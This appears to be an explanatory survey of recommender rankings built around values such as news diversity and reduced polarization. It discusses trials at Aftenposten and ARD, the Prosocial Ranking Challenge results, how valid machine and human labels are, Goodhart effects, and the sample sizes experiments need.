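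Readers didn't notice the extra variety, however. In a later survey, people who saw the lists with different texts rated them more relevant than the ordinary lists (3.69 against 3.38 out of 5) but slightly less varied (3.48 against 3.67), although the difference in variety could be due to chance. Only about 1.5% of those asked responded, and the two lists ran in different weeks, so the survey is weak evidence. Still, it gives publishers a reason to ask readers about variety as well as calculate it.

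A publisher can set targets for more than categories. *D-RDW* sets them for mentions of political parties and for the emotional tone of articles. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) uses frames, the angles from which articles present an issue. For example, two articles in the "news" category may both cover immigration, one as a matter of border security and the other as a matter of nurse shortages. Such targets are closer to what Helberger's models require, but software is more likely to misidentify a frame than a section label.

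### What happens on live news and broadcasting sites

Many traditional publishers let editors choose the most important stories and personalize only part of the page. The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten tested a mixture of the two for a month. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) compared the newspaper's usual unpersonalized ranking with one in which a personalized recommender determined 20% of the score. Readers who saw the partly personalized ranking clicked more, scrolled less and spent more time on the articles they opened. They also read a wider range of articles and depended less on the most popular ones.

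Extra clicks on recommendations don't always mean people read more overall. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a Google News test, published in 2010, in which a new method raised clicks on recommended stories by 30% but did not raise clicks on the home page as a whole. The recommendations apparently drew readers away from other parts of the page.

In 2019, Lu and colleagues tested an editorial value directly by changing a Dutch financial newspaper's recommendations to favor "dynamism", mainly by giving more weight to recent articles. Over ten days, with about 1,100 readers, the recommendations became more recent and more diverse, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Recency is unusually easy to rank for, though, because every article has a date.

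Germany's public broadcaster ARD compared five ways of recommending videos in April 2025, with 109,318 registered users of its streaming service. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, measured by clicks and three indicators of public value. The table leaves out two other personalized methods, which did slightly worse on clicks.

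| | Random | Editors' list | Best personalized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations clicked | 0.95% | 1.20% | 3.87% |
| Share of the catalog recommended to anyone | 100% | 3.6% | 78.6% |
| Diversity within a list | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Recommendations from the most popular 2% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 79.4% |

Personalization spread attention over far more of the catalog than the editors' list did, but each user's personalized list was slightly less diverse. The comparison puts the editors' list at a disadvantage, because ARD did not update it during the two weeks and showed each user a random selection from it.

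Random recommendations did best on all three of ARD's indicators of public value, yet no broadcaster would consider them good public service. High coverage can also work against a shared agenda, because more people watch the same program when everyone chooses from the same short list of highlights. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* therefore treats commonality as a public-service principle alongside diversity and proposes measuring both. ARD's indicators don't include commonality.

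In a study of public broadcasters, Iordache (2025) argues that organizational, ideological and political circumstances limit what public-service algorithms can achieve. A publisher can still choose which articles its algorithm can rank and which part of the page to leave to its editors. The researchers who later inserted news into social media feeds for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not have that control over the rest of the feed.

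## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: five alternative rankings tested for six months

Most of the rankings described so far ran for only a few days or weeks, on a single platform or on old data. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five rankings at once on the feeds of 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election. On average, the new rankings made people slightly less polarized but slightly worsened their experience of the platforms.

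### A competition to choose the rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), a call for entries from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, offered $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms. Up to ten finalists would get $1,000 each, and those who delivered a version fast and secure enough to run would share another $50,000. Testing one ranking cost about $50,000, so the academic judges could pick no more than five.

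The judges looked for a change in people's knowledge, well-being or conflicts that seemed desirable, and a plausible theory of how the ranking would cause it. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a ranking also could not make people want to leave the experiment. This ruled out the most drastic ideas. One finalist, from the Indiana University research center CNetS, wanted to promote posts that drew positive reactions from people with a range of political views, but its ranking was not among the five tested.

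Google's Jigsaw built two of the five rankings and helped fund the experiment. Jonathan Stray, who led the project, worked on a third with Magdalena Wojcieszak, who was also a judge. The rules barred judges from assessing entries in which they had an interest. Random assignment keeps such ties from biasing the comparison between groups, but they could still have influenced which rankings were chosen for testing.

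### How the extension changed a feed

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension fetched the first posts, usually about 50, and sent their text to the team's server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts, and it returned the new list after half a second. Advertisements and posts without text kept their places. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back in their original order, so differences in speed can't explain the results.

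The team randomly assigned one seventh of the participants to each ranking and two sevenths to the control group. For the first two weeks after signing up, everyone saw the platform's own ranking, which gave the team a record of their normal behavior.

The team screened more than 250,000 people through over a dozen market research firms and spent more than $400,000, mostly on recruitment. For a few weeks, it essentially used up the industry's supply of participants.

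### The five rankings

*Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by the average of six scores from Jigsaw's language classifiers: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The team had planned to use a seventh, nuance, but dropped it because the classifier mostly picked out long comments.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracted points for divisive and abusive language:

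score = B − ½P − ½T

Here B is the average of the same six scores. P covers divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and T covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose an angry but well-argued comment has a B of 0.5, a P of 0.6 and a T of 0.4, while a friendly remark has a B of 0.3 and a P and T of 0. Uprank Bridging ranks the angry comment first. With the subtraction, the angry comment scores 0 and the friendly remark still scores 0.3, so the friendly remark ranks first.

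Both of these rankings only reordered items the platform had already selected. On average, an item moved by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The other three added posts from outside that selection and did not change comments.

*Diverse Approval* replaced every post about political or social issues. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated possible replacements from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find them. A post needed a rating of at least 3 for both. If fewer than 15% of a feed's posts were about such issues, the ranking added more. Unlike Community Notes, this ranking relied on a model's predictions, which the team did not systematically check.

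*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political 20% of posts. The replacements showed people defying stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for Black Americans, or reported surprising facts, such as Texas producing more solar energy than California. The ranking also used each participant's survey answers on nine issues to find posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse. It filtered out outrage, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan posts.

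*Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services considered reliable, without removing any other posts. It took a quarter of the inserted posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the center. It chose stories similar to what the participant had been seeing and limited them to 15% of a day's posts. It was meant to increase people's knowledge of the news, while the other four rankings were meant to reduce polarization.

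Because of software delays, the rankings started at different times. The two Jigsaw rankings began on 6 September. The other three began on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October. The experiment lasted nearly six months, but the last survey took place between 10 and 20 January, so it measured attitudes after about 18 weeks of the Jigsaw rankings, 14 weeks of the others on X and Reddit, and 12 weeks of the others on Facebook.

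### Small changes in attitudes

The table shows the average effect of all five rankings compared with the control group. The 95% intervals follow from the team's standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Reported experience on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Trust in people generally | +0.062 | 0.005 to 0.119 |
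| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 |

The polarization index combines how warmly people feel toward each party, compared with the other, and how comfortable they would be having friends from each. On a 100-point scale, people felt about 40 points warmer toward their own party than the other on average, and the rankings reduced this gap by 1.5 points, or less than 4%. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares this reduction to reversing about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States.

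The 95% interval for the 1.5-point figure runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1, so only the combined index is statistically significant. About half of the change came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which the index counts as an improvement. Someone who wants citizens to like their opponents more without becoming disillusioned with their own side would value the result less.

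Trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The survey scale ran from 0 (most people can be trusted) to 100 (you can't be too careful), so the team must have reversed the scores if a positive number means more trust, though its description doesn't say so.

The experience index combined people's answers about whether they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a negative experience, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The team doesn't know why the answers got worse, but suggests that news about the other party can be depressing and that some rankings replaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. It also admits that it never properly tested the rankings on users before the experiment.

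The team also put short surveys in participants' feeds, but few people answered. None of these results was significant, and the estimate pointed toward colder feelings about the other party.

### Results by ranking

An asterisk marks estimates that are significant at the usual 5% level. Times are in minutes per day.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
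|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Promoting constructive language did not significantly reduce polarization by itself, but promoting it while demoting toxic language did. This doesn't prove that demotion made the difference, because the two estimates are only 0.027 SD apart and the team could not distinguish them statistically. The result fits the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which moving hostile posts down was enough to warm people's feelings. The version with demotion is the only ranking that significantly reduced polarization without significantly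 worsening people's experience.

Add News reduced polarization about as much but had no detectable effect on news knowledge, which it was meant to improve. Survey participants saw five recent headlines, some altered to be false, and were asked which were true. The estimated effect of Add News was −0.089 SD, and its interval excludes a gain above about 0.04 SD. Perhaps most people hear about the biggest stories anyway, or five headlines are too few to detect what they learned from the extra posts.

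Diverse Approval had the smallest effect on polarization, although its idea is the closest to that of Community Notes. GPT-4o-mini may have predicted the two parties' tastes poorly, or bland posts that both sides accept may have little effect. The team also changed this ranking several times during the experiment, for example by admitting outlets with a wider range of political views. The result is therefore weak evidence against ranking by real approval from both sides.

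### How reliable is the fall in polarization?

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the experiment's public registration, lists ten main outcomes. If a team tests ten unrelated outcomes and nothing has really changed, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold. The registration mentions no correction for this, and the team's results include none. The simplest correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005. The finding of a worse experience would remain significant, but the fall in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not.

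That correction is arguably too strict, since four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization and polarization was always a central outcome. The team also stresses that the estimates for all five rankings point the same way, but this agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be, because each ranking was compared with the same control group. If that group happened to become a little more polarized for other reasons, all five rankings would look better.

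Dropouts could also have distorted the comparison. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and most of those missing from the final sample removed it within a week, before anyone's feed had changed, so the new rankings can't have driven them away. Later losses matter more. Only 53% of the remaining participants completed a follow-up survey, so the results on attitudes come from about 5,000 people. Completion rates in the treated and control groups differed by only 0.3 percentage points, and no single ranking's rate differed from the control group's by more than 2.2 points. The team also found that people whose background made them likely to finish did so equally often in both groups. This is reassuring, but the groups could still have lost people who differed in ways the team did not measure.

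The group sizes in the team's main comparison table add up to 9,709, not 9,386. According to the supplement, nearly all of the extra people kept the extension for a week but never completed the first survey. The supplement gives the larger total as 9,701 elsewhere and doesn't explain the remaining eight people, who are too few to affect the results.

Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and about 62% were Democrats. The estimated fall in polarization was similar for Democrats and others, but reported experience worsened by about 0.05 SD among Democrats, compared with 0.015 SD among everyone else. News knowledge fell only among non-Democrats, by 0.15 SD. The team compared many subgroups, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but a platform that adopted such a ranking should check for them.

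The results most likely reflect a small, real reduction in polarization, but a single experiment with an uncorrected p-value of 0.02 can't firmly establish it.

### Did the new rankings cost the platforms attention?

The team's headline figures are a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 0.2 minutes on Reddit and a rise of 0.32 minutes on X. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browser, so these are changes of roughly 7% to 11%. (Two supplementary tables label the same measure as minutes per day per hour of earlier use, which would make the changes much smaller.)

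The headline figures also seem to cover only the two Jigsaw rankings, not all five. They match the team's separately reported combined result for those two to within 0.001 minutes on all three platforms. A simple average of all five rankings is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

The method of comparison probably explains this. The team's formula compares people on the same date who are the same number of days past their start date. Most of the control group has a start date in September, so most users of the three rankings that started in October have no match and drop out of the calculation. The polarization result comes from a different formula and doesn't have this problem, since the five separate estimates average −0.026 SD.

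The rise on X is the most surprising result, and the team says it doesn't know the cause. Chance may explain part of the rise. Before the rankings changed, the treated groups spent 0.9 minutes less on X than the control group and 1.1 minutes more on Facebook. Chance differences like these tend to shrink with time, which would look like a rise on X and a fall on Facebook. The fall on Reddit doesn't fit this explanation.

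The registered main measure was total time across the three platforms. It fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 11 seconds, with an interval from a fall of 0.40 minutes to a rise of 0.03. The result is compatible with no loss and with a loss of nearly 5%, so "without reducing engagement" is too strong a summary. The experiment does rule out a large loss of time on the computer. The total number of likes, shares and similar actions also did not change significantly.

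The extension could not record phone use. If people disliked their new Facebook feed and opened the app on their phones instead, the experiment showed a drop in use even though the company had lost none. If they became less interested in Facebook altogether and used it less on their phones too, the company lost more use than the experiment showed.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team concludes that we can't assume platforms have found the best trade-off between business and social benefit. The result on X is consistent with this, but Kleinberg and colleagues argued that longer sessions are not always better for users. X may also never have been trying to maximize time spent, since its formula adds up many predicted actions.

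Other field experiments suggest that alternative rankings lose less engagement when they keep more of the platform's own ranking. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram tried chronological feeds that ignored predicted engagement entirely, and people spent noticeably less time on the platforms. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports no significant change in time spent in a 2020 experiment that kept Facebook's ranking but demoted posts from politically like-minded sources. The five rankings here also started from the platforms' own selections, and their total loss of engagement was small.

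The team also committed in its registration to measuring how many participants were still using each platform in the fifth month, but it has not yet published that result.

### Why the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found nothing

Nyhan and colleagues were part of a large collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 election. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Other experiments in the collaboration gave people chronological feeds or limited reshared posts, and none detectably changed affective polarization.

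The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is the closest comparison, because it adjusted an existing ranking for three months. For 23,377 users, it cut the share of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36%. The share from the other political side rose only from 21% to 28%, because many of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources. The team found no significant effects on eight political attitudes after correcting for the number of tests.

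The experiment was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. In its sample, it could reliably detect changes in affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. Its estimates for all Facebook users were less precise, and the team claims only to rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the results differ because the rankings differed, which is plausible. Facebook's experiment changed who the posts came from but hardly changed their tone, since uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. A ranking that selects for respectful posts or against insulting ones changes tone much more. The results may also differ less than they appear to, because an effect of 0.01 or 0.02 SD would fit both experiments but be statistically significant in only one.

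In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the chronological experiment. In summer 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to use either the "For You" feed or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants had been using the "For You" feed beforehand and others the chronological feed, so the team could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off.

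Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant political effect. People who switched it on started following conservative activists, and the chronological feed also shows posts from accounts a person follows. Turning off an algorithm after years of use may therefore leave much of its influence in place. But people had chosen their original feeds, so those who started with the algorithm may also have differed from those who started without it in ways the team could not measure.

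Neither switch changed affective polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured polarization but not opinions on policy, so a ranking could have moved participants to the left or right without the team noticing. This matters most for rankings that add outside posts, because someone has to choose the sources.

A finding by Gauthier and colleagues also helps explain why adding news can change a feed so much. On X, news outlets produced 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, so Add News partly restored the news that X's ranking had removed.

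### Smaller than a conversation, but easier to repeat

In a 2021 experiment, Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. This reduced the gap in their feelings toward the parties by 0.96 points, or about 0.03 SD. Add News had a similar effect without asking users to do anything. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also cites the 2.1-point change found by Piccardi and colleagues, and sees these results as the beginning of a replicable line of research.

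The three figures are based on slightly different measures. Piccardi and colleagues reported warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points here combine more warmth toward the other party with less warmth toward one's own. The new result would be roughly half as large if it counted only warmth toward the other party. Still, three experiments with different methods have now found changes in the same direction, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

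Other ways to reduce polarization have larger immediate effects. A 2025 review by Holliday and colleagues found an average improvement of 5.4 points from interventions such as watching an advertisement, taking a quiz or talking to someone from the other party. That is more than three times the effect of the five rankings. But these interventions usually happen once, their effects fade, and someone has to persuade people to take part, whereas a platform can apply a ranking to everyone every day.

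The experiment doesn't support the team's claim that the effects of an algorithmic change are "permanent, and potentially compounding". The team measured attitudes while the rankings were running, not after they stopped, and has not shown that the effect grew between the November and January surveys. The results do suggest that an effect can last beyond the first few weeks of novelty.

### Would the effect be larger across a whole platform?

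The team gives three reasons to expect this. The first is that most people use social media mainly on phones, where participants' feeds stayed the same. The amount of altered content was small. Before the rankings changed, half of the participants with Facebook data spent less than 2.6 minutes a day there on a computer. If someone did half of their scrolling on a computer and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, changing the phone feed too would double the effect to about 0.05 SD. But Piccardi and colleagues found similar effects from very different changes in exposure, so proportional growth is only a guess.

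People who become less polarized may also like and share fewer hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. The team cites earlier research that supports this. But the initial effect was only 0.027 SD, so the additional effect on friends might be too small to notice.

Finally, politicians, journalists and other creators might write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it. This could matter more than all the other effects, but it could also backfire, as Facebook's change to favor meaningful interactions did. Some creators would become more respectful, while others would learn to phrase the same accusations politely. An experiment that changes only a few thousand feeds gives creators no reason to write differently.

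As Milli and colleagues point out, the 2020 experiments could not measure such effects either. If measuring these effects would have made the new rankings look better, it might also have revealed harm from the engagement rankings that the 2020 experiments missed.

A platform that changed every feed would also have to deal with the worse experience that participants reported. Participants were paid and could still see their usual feeds on their phones. The platform's users would have no such alternative, and some might leave. The argument about phones is a good reason to expect a somewhat larger effect, but nobody yet knows whether the responses of creators and dissatisfied users would add to it or cancel it.

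### What has followed

The team published these results in March 2026 and expects to write at least two more papers. It recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 1.2 million that they wrote, but has not yet analyzed the text. That analysis could show whether people who saw more constructive posts wrote more constructively. The team plans to release the data after removing personal information.

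In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026), one of the researchers, discussed the difficulty of choosing outcomes and the project's reliance on toxicity scores. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) explores a cheaper way to test such rankings, using language models in place of users. It notes that extension studies need technical skill, money and consenting users, while platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access. Researchers could use simulated users to help eliminate weak ideas, but they would still need experiments on people to find out whether the simulations predict real changes in attitude.

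Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools for creating custom feeds on Bluesky and related apps. People will choose these feeds themselves, so researchers will find it harder to separate the effects of a ranking from the traits of the people who choose it.

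## Why values are hard to measure and what the errors cost

When a ranking misses its aim, as Add News did with people's knowledge of the news, the cause may lie anywhere in a chain of steps. Someone chooses a value and defines it. A person or a model uses the definition to label items, and the platform uses the labels to order the feed. People see some of the items, react to them, and may change in a lasting way, which may affect society. The table shows which steps researchers have measured, starting with the label. "Assumed" means the published work reports no measurement of that step.

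| Case | Label | Order | What people saw | Immediate response | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels survey model | Measured | Assumed | Partly | Measured | Partly |
| Twitter's anchor model | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Community Notes | Partly | Measured | Measured | Measured | Assumed |
| Hostility scores on X | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured | Next day only |
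| Language models on YouTube | Partly | Measured | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Value sliders | Measured | Measured | In a test only | Recognition only | Assumed |
| NAILS on newspaper data | Assumed | Measured | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Partly | Measured | Partly | Measured | Up to 18 weeks |

Researchers can often measure the label and the order without changing anyone's feed, so most of the cases cover them. Only the Prosocial Ranking Challenge followed people's attitudes for months, and no case measured an effect on society as a whole. The table leaves out the definition because an experiment can't check it in the same way. For example, people have to argue about whether less hostility between parties is a good definition of healthy democratic debate.

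Errors build up along the chain. Suppose each step depends only on the one before it, and neighboring steps correlate at 0.7. The correlation falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 over two steps and to about 0.24 over four. A label can therefore match raters' judgments well but correlate only weakly with what happens to readers.

### A measure can be consistent and wrong

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies two tests from the social sciences to computational systems. A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

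One example is a model that rated teachers by their students' test scores. It gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the model was probably unreliable.

American health programs used models to choose patients for extra care. The models predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs cost the most. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this, because cost was not a valid measure of need. Similarly, predicting clicks more accurately doesn't make clicks a better measure of value.

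Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, several of which apply to feeds. A measure should cover the whole construct, but the hostility score misses a polite proposal to close polling stations. It should not pick up something else, as Jigsaw's "nuance" classifier did when it mostly found long comments. It should also predict related outcomes, so posts labeled "caring" might be expected to make some readers more helpful. Validity also depends on the consequences of using the measure, and schools that used the teacher ratings encouraged teachers to teach to the test.

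Some constructs have several reasonable meanings. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about formulas for fairness are really disputes about what fairness is. Diversity in news raises the same problem, because participatory and deliberative editors can agree on every calculation and still prefer different lists.

### What agreement with human raters establishes

Researchers usually test a language model's labels by comparing them with people's. Among the papers that *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed, 22 compared a model's labels with a reference set, and 16 of these used labels or survey answers from people. Five papers did not report how well the people agreed with one another.

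Agreement between a model's labels and a person's is a form of reliability. It is evidence of validity only to the extent that the person's labels are valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that matching a measure that hasn't been properly validated can create a false sense of security.

*Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ratings could be checked against a known outcome. Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human raters to judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates, then checked whether the daters had exchanged contact details. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, though in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. This is a single study, and more about prediction than labeling,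 but it shows how two raters can agree because they make the same mistake.

Low agreement with human raters doesn't prove that a model is wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert who did not know which labels came from people sometimes rejected the interpretation the human raters shared and accepted the model's.

Percent agreement is especially misleading for rare qualities. If 10% of posts are hostile and two raters each label a random 10% of posts as hostile, they will still agree on 82% of posts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this pattern in four sets of labels in which fewer than 14% were positive. People agreed on more than 85% of items, but their agreement was below 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters had received no training, so a trained team would probably have done better.

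A team can make labels more reliable by averaging more raters. When Epstein and colleagues had people rate posts for 19 values, two people's ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.2. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation r and assume that raters make independent errors, the averages of two groups of k raters correlate at:

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

That gives 0.5 for groups of four and 0.8 for groups of sixteen. But if all the raters mistake anger for contempt, a group of sixteen will still make that mistake, and more consistently than a group of four.

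Pita's remedy is to split a construct into the parts its theory requires, have the model quote the passage that supports each part, and combine the parts by a written rule. For "caring", the parts would include someone suffering and an author who treats the suffering as morally important. People can then see which part went wrong. The method still depends on the rules for each part. When those rules overlap, as they do in the hostility score, the parts partly measure the same thing.

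### What a noisy label costs

Suppose a platform scores its posts with a proxy for a value and shows the top 10%. If the proxy and the true value are jointly normal, these posts average 1.75 standard deviations (SD) above the mean on the proxy. Their average true value is above the mean by 1.75 SD times the correlation between the two.

| Correlation with the true value | Average true value of the top 10% | Share worse than the average post |
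|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 SD | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 SD | 16% |
| 0.8 | 1.40 SD | 2% |
| 1.0 | 1.75 SD | 0% |

One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between its predictions of survey answers and the actual answers. At that correlation, the platform gets a fifth of the gain it would get from a perfect label. But if the label's errors are unrelated to engagement, ranking posts with high label scores above popular ones loses about as much engagement with a poor label as with a good one. A company that tries a value with a poor label may then conclude that the value isn't worth the lost engagement, when a better label would have made it worthwhile.

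The table assumes random errors. Systematic errors can harm a particular group even if the label is accurate on average. For example, a model might label 1,000 posts by Greens and 1,000 by Blues, with 100 hostile posts in each set. If it wrongly labels 100 harmless Blue posts as hostile and gets everything else right, it is 95% accurate, but a ranking that demotes posts labeled hostile will demote twice as many posts by Blues as by Greens. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) argues more generally that a model with 95% accuracy can badly bias a study's results if its errors are related to what the study compares.

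Pita cites a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. In 10 of 19 categories, the models' errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics. A smaller model trained on the researchers' own labels had this problem in only one category, so the task was not the cause. A platform should therefore check a label's errors separately for each group of authors the label might affect.

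### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists several ways this can happen, including selecting for errors in the measure, selecting extreme cases where the usual relationship no longer holds, and deliberate gaming.

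Selection on error happens even if nobody tries to game the system. The posts with the highest scores tend to be ones that the label overrates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from selecting by an imperfect measure depends on how often very large errors occur. The measure remains useful even under strict selection if its errors follow a bell curve, but stricter selection can make the result worse if very large errors are more common than that.

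For example, a classifier for kindness might work well on 9,900 posts but give its highest scores to 100 spam posts full of kind words. Spam would then make up 10% of the top 1,000 posts and all of the top 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with such errors, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive, even if the measure correlates with the goal at 0.99. Feeds routinely select a smaller share than that.

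A platform can limit the problem by capping the reward, as with the fixed boost that Meta staff described for videos above a threshold. The spam in the example would then get the same boost as genuinely kind posts instead of a larger one, and other terms in the ranking could separate the two.

### How creators respond

Facebook's 2018 change to favor "meaningful social interactions" is the best-known case of creators adapting to a score. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that an internal points system counted a like as 1 point, an emoji reaction as 5 and a significant comment as 30. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

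These accounts come from people with something at stake. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate. The article also reports that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in 15 months, but this followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise. Still, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in several countries, which makes the general pattern credible.

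Counts of what creators published provide firmer evidence. *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news* (Bauer and Soulié, 2025) examines 23,283 Instagram posts by French news outlets from before and after Instagram began favoring video in May 2022. Engagement with video posts rose by 45% relative to posts with pictures, and the outlets increased the share of their posts with video by 5% on average. The largest increase came only after Instagram announced in late July that it would reconsider the change, so a test lasting two or three weeks would have missed most of the response.

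YouTube stopped personalizing children's videos in January 2020 as part of a legal settlement. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 5,066 popular American channels and found that creators of children's videos produced 18% less content. The settlement also ended personalized advertising on these videos, so lost income probably explains some of the drop.

Adaptation can have benefits. Bauer and Soulié found that the outlets' posts also improved in technical quality. A proxy keeps working if the easiest way to score well on it is to do what the value requires. For example, if trained evaluators check a newspaper's facts, the newspaper can improve its score by getting them right. But a writer can improve the score from a classifier that rewards curious-sounding posts by adding a few questions, without being any more curious.

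### Why broad attitudes rarely move

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually shift broad outcomes, such as well-being and polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. A shift of 0.05 SD would move someone in the middle of the population past about 2% of people.

A person's well-being depends on work, health, family and much else, and a new ranking changes only part of one activity. More specific outcomes are easier to change. One platform told the workshop that it was possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but quite difficult to raise general well-being. An internal Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative comparison with other people by 2% but had no effect on well-being.

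Behavior can also respond strongly to small changes. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a campaign on a video platform altered at most one in 400 recommendations, yet total use rose by about 2% and night use by nearly 15% that week. So rankings can influence people even when their attitudes stay the same. Measuring only attitudes would have missed this change, which could affect people's sleep.

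### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment has 80% power if it would find a real effect of a given size four times out of five. For a simple comparison of two equal groups at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed is:

people per group = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

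Surveying people before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can then adjust for differences that already existed. As *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) explains, adjusting for an earlier measurement cuts the variance by a fraction equal to the square of that measurement's correlation with the outcome. With a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls by 49%, and so does the required number of participants.

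| True effect | No earlier survey | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 per group | 800 | 300 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 per group | 3,200 | 1,200 |
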